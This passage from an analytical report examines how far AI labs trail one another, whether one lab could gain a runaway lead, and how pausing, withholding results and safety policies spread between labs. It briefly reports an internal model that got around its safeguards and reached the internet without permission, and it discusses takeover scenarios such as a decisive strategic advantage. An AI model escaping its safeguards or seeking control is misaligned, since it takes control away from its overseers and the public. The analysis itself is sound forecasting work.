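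K3 was also well behind at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the best models wrote exploits that could run any code on the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. Fedasiuk's claim therefore holds for some kinds of programming, but not for AI ability in general.

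All these lags measure the time since the frontier was at K3's level. A lag can also be measured forward, as the time until Chinese models reach the level of today's best closed model. The two measures are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in April, and in July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it around 7 March 2027, a lag of 11 months. Measured backward along the same trend lines, the lag was about six months.

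Other labs may catch up faster than this. By November, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 gives Fable 5 and Mythos Preview nearly the same ECI score.

### The leading closed labs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually overtake one another much faster than open developers catch up with them. The table shows how long each lab took to beat a rival's record, based on the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 and scaling01's figure of 160 for Fable 5.

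| Record | ECI score | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 153.5 | 23 days | — | 79 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December 2025) | 154.2 | — | 70 days | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 155.9 | — | 14 days | 70 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 156.6 | 14 days | — | 110 days |

The median time for another lab to catch up is about two months. Anthropic's 110 days would fall to 47 if Mythos Preview were counted. The uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the gaps between records, so many of the record-setting models were effectively tied.

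The lead kept changing hands in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. 佘 says the three companies are taking turns at the top, and notes that people had thought Google was falling behind. In July, scaling01 had placed Google behind Chinese labs on the Intelligence Index and thought its trend was unpromising. A single release can therefore prove a forecast based on a lab's past scores wrong. Some leads have lasted longer, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) credits GPT-4 with the longest run at the top of Epoch's index.

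### What a short lag doesn't prove

Two labs could stay three months apart without exchanging anything if one started three months later and both increased their compute at the same rate and made the same discoveries independently. Distillation, or training aimed at popular benchmarks, could produce the same lag.

Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main factor in how long catching up takes. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, but it took 23 months for an open model to match it. OpenAI kept o1's training method private, yet DeepSeek's R1 matched the preview version of o1 on Raschka's chart in 130 days. One likely reason for the faster catch-up is that by 2025 several companies already had the necessary chips and engineers. R1 also took little compute to train, an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. These are only two cases, and DeepSeek may have learned a lot just from seeing that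 o1 worked.

The lag also doesn't show how much time publication saved. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed six months to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. DeepMind actually had Gopher after seven months. At the low end of the interval, publication may have saved DeepMind little time, but at the high end it probably saved about a year or more, because a lab that had only just found the scaling laws would still have needed to train a model. Cottier doubts that independent discovery played much part in practice.

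Release dates can also be a poor guide to when a lab caught up. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out 165 days after o1's preview. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic already had the technique working for nearly all of those 165 days. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true interval between the labs' results is unknown.

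### Whether borrowing can offset a tenfold compute gap

Ho doubts that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up by borrowing improvements from other labs. He argues that borrowing narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more. If both labs adopt the same improvement, the tenfold gap remains. Labs with more compute can also borrow from those with less, and they can run more experiments.

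A lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might still need three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to do most of the research themselves despite what they learn from others.

One of Ho's examples is RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure system that a small academic team built within seven months of DeepMind demonstrating a similar system, AlphaFold 2, in late 2020. DeepMind had not yet published its method, and the team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or training techniques. On a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, though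 this depends on how efficiently the team ran its chips.

After o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Ho accepts that such a breakthrough could upset his conclusion. But OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, made this one, and Ho thinks richer labs are more likely to make the next. He also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. He admits that this estimate isn't directly comparable with a gap in compute.

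Results since Ho wrote in April 2026 look less favourable to his view. scaling01 finds that Chinese labs' scores on the Intelligence Index have risen faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite the Chinese labs' smaller compute budgets. The trend lines cross in late 2027 on that index but don't cross on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also an imperfect test of Ho's view, because his tenfold figure compares Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu, not Moonshot.

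佘 offers K3.1 Pro as further evidence. After American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released no major flagship model for about two months, which critics took as a sign that they couldn't progress without copying. Moonshot improved its model anyway, which counts against the idea that Chinese progress consists entirely of distillation. But Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training, so it would have kept anything K3 had learned from other labs' models.

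An earlier Moonshot model gives a rough idea of how much a tenfold gap in compute matters. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 11 times as much. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, 148.2 against 150.0. By then, however, OpenAI had GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, so K2.5 still trailed the newest frontier model by six points.

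Simple arithmetic shows why a short lag and a large compute gap can go together. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently a lab's methods use it. If two labs have equally good methods and their effective compute grows at the same rate, then

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If both labs triple their compute every year and better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows 18-fold a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about 10 months behind. If distillation cut the compute that lab needs by another factor of four, the lag would fall to about four months. These growth rates are uncertain, but a lag of a few months is compatible with Ho's claim that the poorer lab can't take the lead.

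Ho guesses that the compute gap between American and Chinese labs has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the capability gap has too. He thinks the compute gap could widen over the next two or three years, as American companies build enormous data centres and export controls limit China's supply of chips. If it does, Chinese open models should fall further behind the closed frontier. Raschka's figures show no sign of this so far: R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64.

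## What the measures say about one lab pulling far ahead

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been overtaking one another every couple of months, and open-weight developers usually catch up within several more months. These lags reflect past conditions, and one lab could still pull away if its research sped up or its rivals lost access to its methods.

### A simple equation for a lead

Suppose a leading lab makes *g* months of progress every month, where one month of progress is what it used to achieve in a month. A follower working alone would make *r*. Papers, new staff, distillation and other spillovers also close a fraction *s* of the gap, *D*, each month. Then

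monthly change in the gap = *g* − *r* − (*s* × *D*)

A larger gap gives the follower more to borrow, so the gap eventually settles at

*D* = (*g* − *r*) ÷ *s*

The values in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the three for a real lab. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

| | *g* | *r* | *s* | Gap in months of progress | Calendar lag in months |
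|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Spillovers halve | 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader doubles its speed | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14 | 7 |
| Both double their speed | 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 4 |

When the leader doubles its speed, its lead more than triples, from four months of progress to 14. But the leader now makes 14 months of progress in seven months, so someone comparing dates would think the lead had less than doubled. If the follower also doubles its speed, the calendar lag doesn't change.

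The calendar lag is even more misleading just after the leader speeds up. The gap takes about seven months to get halfway to its new level. For the first five of those months, the calendar lag stays at or slightly below four months, although the gap nearly doubles. The lag stays low because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old, slower speed, and it has more to borrow now that the gap is wider. The falling lag on Raschka's chart therefore fits open developers catching up, but it also fits a lead that has recently started to grow.

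So far, *g* has been fixed. In the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008, each improvement helps an AI find the next one. Suppose each month of progress a lab has made adds *a* to its speed. The leader is *D* months further along, so it gains an extra *a* × *D* on the follower each month, while spillovers narrow the gap by *s* × *D*. If *s* is larger than *a*, the gap still levels off, but at a larger size. With *a* = 0.05, the four-month gap in the starting case would become eight months. If *a* is larger than *s*, the gap grows faster and faster. In these terms, Hanson expected *s* to be larger than *a*, and Yudkowsky expected the opposite.

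### What could widen or narrow the gap

People who expect AI progress to stay distributed point to short catch-up times, researchers who change employers, and a history of many small advances. These job changes raise *s*. Small advances keep *g* close to *r*, because a lab that misses one loses little.

Catch-up times are harder to interpret because they show only the ratio of the difference in speed to *s*. A follower that borrows heavily can therefore have the same lag as one that hardly borrows at all. Speeds of 1 and 0.6 with an *s* of 0.1 produce a four-month gap, but so do speeds of 1 and 0.96 with an *s* of 0.01. If all spillovers stopped, the gap after two years would be nearly 14 months in the first case and about five in the second.

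The arguments for a local lead also affect different parts of the equation. Secrecy would lower *s*. A shortage of chips would lower the follower's own speed, and spillovers don't supply chips. Such a shortage could matter a great deal, since compute seems to explain more of the rise in top scores than anything else. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the two companies can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. The two men left open whether anything could counter this centralisation. But even if the forecast is right, it would mean that both companies leave the other labs behind, without giving either a lead over the other.

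Some improvements may also be too specific to one lab's systems to help other labs. DeepSeek kept its inference engine private partly because outsiders would have had to rework it. If AI systems do research much as people do, by proposing a change to the training recipe and testing it, other labs could use the results once they heard about them. But if they mostly tune one lab's code to its own chips and data, a rival with different systems would gain little even from a complete leak.

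Automated research could also close off hiring, the channel that carries the most tacit knowledge between labs. A rival can hire an engineer who remembers which experiments failed. If an AI system ran the experiments, much of that knowledge would be in the lab's logs and the model's weights, which rivals could not get by recruiting. They could still steal them, but theft is a much less regular source of know-how than recruitment.

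### Whether AI is speeding up its owners' research

*g* would rise most if a lab's AI did much of the lab's research. *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues' report on an expert workshop, describes two views of how AI companies already use AI in research. Some people see it as a sign that full automation is coming, possibly with a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

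The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

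Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are modest evidence about spillovers, since Anthropic must believe that rivals could use what METR saw.

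The interval is wide enough to make a large difference to the leader's eventual lead. With *r* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.1, a leader moving at 1.3 times its old speed would end up seven months of progress ahead, and one moving at three times its old speed would end up 24 months ahead. The calendar lags would be about five and eight months, so it would be hard to tell from release dates which case was true.

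By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's AI research and development, though it says AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

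The two statements may be compatible. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research alone. If such help halved the time spent on tasks that make up a fifth of a project, the project would finish only 10% sooner. Engineers would notice this every day, but it could be hard to see in a chart of the lab's progress. The interview also came later than the report, and a company has reasons to sound cautious in a safety assessment and confident when it explains its success. Kavukcuoglu's remark is therefore weak evidence that Google's overall pace had changed since October.

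In October, Epoch AI found Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Google should have fallen behind if Anthropic had doubled its speed while Google's stayed the same. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. Google's best score in February was 156.6, so it had been rising by about 15 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had earlier reported for the frontier. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI may have adjusted the scale in the meantime. Still, Google was near the top after improving at about the usual pace, so the best public models probably hadn't been improving twice as fast. METR's figure compares Anthropic with its own earlier record, and some of the gain may be in models that Anthropic hasn't released.

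Tests of public models suggest that human judgement is still needed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, report that skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that they couldn't yet automate that work.

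Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. A lab whose AI could handle the coding but not choose research directions would still speed up, but it would need experienced people to direct the work, and rivals could hire them. The evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the lab is working faster, while the tests suggest that at least one important part of research still depends on people. Both can be true, though the tests cover only models that METR and Epoch AI could use.

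### Forecasts

The mathematical results of 2026 have changed some people's expectations. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expects automated research to fit so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

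In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge, and that either is high enough that a plan is needed.

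These forecasts cover how fast AI would progress, but not how far apart the labs would be. If three labs automated their research within a few weeks of one another, Patel could be right about the pace and Hanson about the gap between labs. But a fast takeoff would make any existing lead more important, because a lab that automated its research two months before its rivals would progress much faster during those two months. In April, Epoch AI's Anson Ho described the gains from AI-assisted research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. Ho expected that to change within a few years. Ho warned that the labs with the most chips could then pull further ahead, even if the gap in compute stayed the same, because they could run more copies of the best AI.

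### Models that the public never sees

The usual catch-up times all compare models that developers have released or let outsiders test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and some want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use.

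Some achievements of unreleased models are public. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders can see that such systems exist and are very capable, but can't measure them on the same scale as public models.

If each lab waits before releasing a finished model, then

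measured lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

Suppose a follower finishes an equally good model eight months after the leader. If the leader waits six months to release its model and the follower waits one, the release dates will be only three months apart. A leader that became more cautious would therefore seem to be losing its lead. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after unveiling it. If that difference in delays is typical, the measured lag for open-weight models is too short.

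Publication dates can also exaggerate the lag between labs, as they did when DeepMind held back Gopher for longer than OpenAI had held back GPT-3.

A gap between releases can make a lab look weaker than it is. Before Google launched Gemini 4, SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and put its odds of reaching the state of the art again at zero. The firm cited departures from the reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. At the time, Google's best public model outside its cheaper Flash series was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 30 on the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its successor came more than seven months later and scores 53, level with GPT-6 Astra. Google had presumably made much of this progress while its public score did not change.

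Axios gives no size for the gap between internal and public models, and neither company has published one, but one recent case suggests a minimum. Anthropic gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the public first got a model with nearly the same score on Epoch's index, Fable 5, in June or July. The public was therefore behind Anthropic by two or three months, plus however long Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview before April. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, two or three months amounts to four to six months of progress at the old rate. That is as large as many published gaps between rivals, and it comes from a model that Anthropic was willing to show to customers. The models in the Axios report may be further ahead.

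Statistical decompositions share this weakness, because a secret method can raise a lab's developer effect only after the lab releases a model that uses it.

Keeping a model internal can also widen the true gap. The developer can use it for research, which raises *g*. Epoch AI points out that rivals can't buy access to the model and distil it, which lowers *s*. Rivals still learn something from public demonstrations. After Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, every other lab knew that a language model could do it, even if they didn't know how.

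### How large a lead would have to be

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to take complete control of the world. Bostrom argued that the lead required depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, a small head start could be enough, because the leader would finish before anyone else had begun. If it takes decades, rivals would have time to copy the leader or stop it. If it takes months, either outcome is possible.

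Even a long lead in a powerful technology doesn't always bring control. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union in August 1949. The United States did not use its four-year monopoly to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and using them against a large country would have had severe consequences.

Much shorter leads can matter for a particular ability. Kimi K3 was only months behind the closed frontier on general indexes, but in government hacking tests it couldn't write the most powerful exploits that the best models wrote. A country defending its networks would care more about that difference than about how many months behind the model was overall.

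The value of a lead therefore depends on what AI can do at the time. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. This estimate comes from Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Before such a system exists, a three-month lead would be a commercial advantage, but a lab that built one with the same lead would have three months in which no rival had a comparable system to defend with. Whether three months is enough would depend on how quickly the lab, or the AI itself, could act, and on whether anyone outside had noticed.

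The gap equation shows that a calendar lag reveals little about how far ahead a lab has pulled. Suppose a leader's research became ten times faster, with *r* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.1 as before. After six months, it would be ahead by about 45 months of progress at the old rate, but the calendar lag would be only four and a half months. However fast the leader became, the lag could never settle above 1 ÷ *s*, or ten months. The equation probably overstates how quickly the follower would progress, because it assumes that the follower could absorb more than four months' worth of borrowed progress every month. In practice, the follower would have to train new models on its own chips to use any of it.

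### What would tell the two futures apart

Some observations would be more informative than another release-date comparison.

| What to watch | Expected if progress stays distributed | Expected if one lab is pulling away |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in ability between the best models | Stays about the same | Widens, even if the calendar lag doesn't |
| Speed-up from AI research | Similar at several labs | Much larger at one lab, and rising |
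| Results from unreleased models | Rivals get comparable results within months | Only one lab can produce them |
| The top of the rankings | Keeps changing hands | One lab stays there through its rivals' next releases |

Results from unreleased models currently suggest that no single lab will pull far ahead, at least among the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used such models to solve major mathematical problems, so neither seems to be alone at that level. Public rankings also suggest this, although delays before release make them less reliable. However, METR has found a large speed-up at one of the leading labs, and both companies may soon keep their best models to themselves.

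The second row of the table is the hardest to fill in, because METR's estimate and Google's come from different evaluators using different methods. If METR repeated its assessment at OpenAI and Google, it could show whether the labs are speeding up together. The labs would have to give METR the same access that Anthropic did, but they could redact their methods, since METR would need only the overall rates to compare them.

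## What the measures say about the power of one lab's safety choices

A lab that takes more care lowers the risk from its own models. Its effect on the risk from everyone else's models depends on its leverage, meaning how much the world's course changes when one lab changes its behaviour. A lab can make AI safer through four kinds of choice, and each relies on different flows between labs.

| Choice | What raises its leverage | What lowers it |
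|---|---|---|
| Pausing or slowing down | Rivals learn a lot from the lab's papers, staff and models | A close rival does most of its own research |
| Withholding a model or paper | Rivals would need a long time to find the same thing | Recruits, distillation or independent discovery supply it anyway |
| Adopting a safety method | Papers and recruits carry it to labs that also find it useful | The method is expensive or fits only one lab's systems |
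| Setting a policy | Job candidates, customers and lawmakers push other labs to match it | Each lab waits for the others to go first |

### Pausing

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted his company's delay. He calls a six-week pause very substantial because leading American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

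The equation for a lead can show what a longer stop would do. Suppose a leader that is *D* months ahead stops completely. The follower still makes *r* months of progress a month on its own and closes a fraction *s* of the remaining gap by borrowing, so

months until the follower draws level = ln(1 + *s* × *D* ÷ *r*) ÷ *s*

If the leader stops with a four-month lead, and *r* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.1, the follower at first makes a full month of progress every month, 0.6 from its own work and 0.4 from borrowing. It borrows less as the gap closes, and it draws level after about 5.1 months. From then on it has nobody ahead to learn from and moves at 0.6. A year after the stop, the frontier is only 4.1 months past the point where the leader left it. The leader would have moved it 12 months in that time, so the frontier is about 7.9 months short of where it would have been.

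A follower with *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.025 would also have been four months behind before the stop, but the result would be different.

| | *r* = 0.6, *s* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.9, *s* = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before the stop | 4 months | 4 months |
| Time until the follower draws level | 5.1 months | 4.2 months |
| Frontier's shortfall after a year | 7.9 months | 5.0 months |
| Follower's own shortfall after a year | 3.9 months | 1.0 month |

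In both cases, four months of the frontier's shortfall is the leader's head start, and the rest is progress the follower lost because it had less to borrow. A leader that stops slows everyone down if other labs depend on its work, but if they merely trail it, it gives up its lead and changes little else. Release dates can't show whether followers depend on the leader, and other evidence is mixed. MiniMax and Zhipu do much of their own research, which suggests a high *r*, but by Anthropic's account they also use Claude heavily, which suggests a high *s*.

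The equation has only one leader and one follower, which exaggerates a single lab's leverage now that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are nearly level. If one of two tied labs stops, the other keeps advancing the frontier and loses only what it would have learned from the lab that stopped. That loss is zero in the equation, where labs learn only from those ahead of them. The true loss is probably larger, since tied labs make different discoveries. A long stop could also change *r* and *s*. Researchers who want to train large models might leave for labs that still do, and rivals could buy the chips that the lab no longer needed.

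A six-week stop would cut a four-month lead to about 2.6 months in the first case. After a year, the frontier would be a month and a half behind schedule and the follower about one month behind. In the second case, the follower would be less than half a month behind schedule. Anthropic's delay should set it back less than a complete stop of the same length, because it has postponed pretraining rather than all research. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow it for much longer than six weeks.

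Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that pauses by American companies can't achieve enough alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The equation leads to a similar conclusion. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If every American lab stopped, Chinese labs would catch up after about 12 months with *s* at 0.1, or eight with *s* at 0.025.

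Lifland nevertheless wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The equation leaves out this kind of leverage because it assumes nobody else slows down in response. If negotiations failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours slowing down but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

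### Withholding models and papers

A lab that withholds a result keeps the benefit for itself, so its own research needn't slow down. OpenAI waited an estimated four months before publishing GPT-3, and DeepMind waited nine months before publishing Gopher. In case studies for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier writes that both labs seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thinks the delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, but he didn't estimate the effect precisely.

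It is possible to work out an upper limit. Rivals can't lose more time than the lab waits, or more than they would have needed to find the result themselves:

most time rivals can lose = the smaller of (time withheld, time to independent discovery)

If Cottier's central estimate of six months for independent discovery is right, OpenAI's wait to publish could have delayed the next developer by up to four months. If the low end of his interval, one month, is right, neither the wait nor keeping the papers secret permanently could have delayed that developer by more than a month. DeepMind's nine-month wait probably delayed its rivals by less than nine months, because they could already read OpenAI's paper.

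A lab's other releases also matter. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which published datasets, smaller models, software and details of methods each make it easier for others to build the large model. A lab that keeps only its weights private still allows most of this diffusion. It also reveals a lot by advertising what the model can do, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Cottier suggests that labs should question whether they are in a race to publish, because the harm from speeding up the field could outweigh the benefit of being first.

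In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and thought that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in the long term too. He worried more about openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities, because it could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A lab might then be unable to win while using any safety method that slowed its work or made its AI perform worse.

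The gap equation shows how this could happen. If openness doubles *s* from 0.1 to 0.2 and *r* stays at 0.6, the leader's advantage halves to two months. The leader could then stop for only about 2.6 months before the follower drew level, instead of 5.1, so it would have less time to use its influence over the follower's speed. That influence would be slightly greater, though, because the follower would depend more on the leader. A year-long stop would reduce the follower's progress by 4.3 months instead of 3.9.

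Open weights are a special case because a lab can't recall them. It can shut down a service that runs a closed model, but once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep copies, pass them on and train away the safeguards. One lab's restraint therefore has much less effect than one lab's release. Suppose five labs have equally dangerous models and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing the weights. The chance that at least one releases them is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. If one lab commits to never releasing its weights, the chance falls only to 34%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse.

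Anthropic is delaying training, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has now also paused the general release of new advanced models. If Anthropic used those models in its own research, the frontier could move faster rather than slower.

Anthropic has partly addressed this with an experimental waiting period. According to Lotz, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. A lab that trained such a model every four months would spend about 12% of its time waiting, but could keep using the previous model meanwhile. The direct effect on speed is therefore small, and Amodei describes the wait as a small first step.

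### How one safety method spread

A safety method can reduce risk at every lab that copies it. Training from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Amodei, published the method in June 2017. They wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and they tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games.

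OpenAI was applying the method to language models by 2019. In early 2022, it used the method to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, described its own version in April 2022. DeepMind used the method for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, in September 2022, and Meta used it for the chat versions of Llama 2 in July 2023. InstructGPT came nearly five years after the first paper, but Llama 2, a major open-weight release, followed only about a year and a half later.

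The method spread through both papers and job moves, and it also improved the product. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Labs would have had good reason to copy the method even if they cared nothing about safety. The case is therefore strong evidence that useful methods spread, but it offers little evidence that labs would copy a precaution that made their models slower or more expensive. The benefit to safety is also less clear because the method helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which brought more money and competitors into the field.

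Some capabilities can also spread without the source lab's cooperation, while safety methods usually spread only to labs that choose to adopt them. A lab that distils Claude chooses which answers to copy. Its model might pick up some of Claude's caution from those answers, but the lab can filter out the cautious ones or train the caution away.

### How a policy spread

Policies can spread too. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous abilities that would require extra precautions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls it the first such framework from any company. OpenAI published a first version of its own in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By GovAI's count, 11 other companies have now adopted similar frameworks, which have also served as a foundation for laws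 in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic wanted its approach to spread, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists "exportable" as one of three qualities the company wanted the approach to have. But imitation isn't the only explanation for the spread. In May 2024, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish safety frameworks, and many of the later adopters were keeping that promise. Anthropic's example probably made it easier to formulate the request, though we can't tell from the dates alone how many companies would have written a framework without it. The policy may end up having the most influence through the laws, since they also apply to companies that would not have copied Anthropic voluntarily.

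Amodei calls the intended process a "Race to the Top." For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff spreads policies even to companies the candidates never join. He offers no figures, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Rival labs could check his claim by comparing the dates of their policy changes with candidates' reasons for turning them down.

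More recently, the practice of publishing pretraining loss spread from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss over time. He suggested that each lab adopt "common limits" based partly on loss and not cross them until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by releasing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He supports shared measures but lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

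This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because Kaplan says he is responding to Pachocki. But publishing a curve is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than stopping at a limit. It also gives rivals information about how good the lab's pretraining is, so a disclosure made for safety can be a small spillover.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

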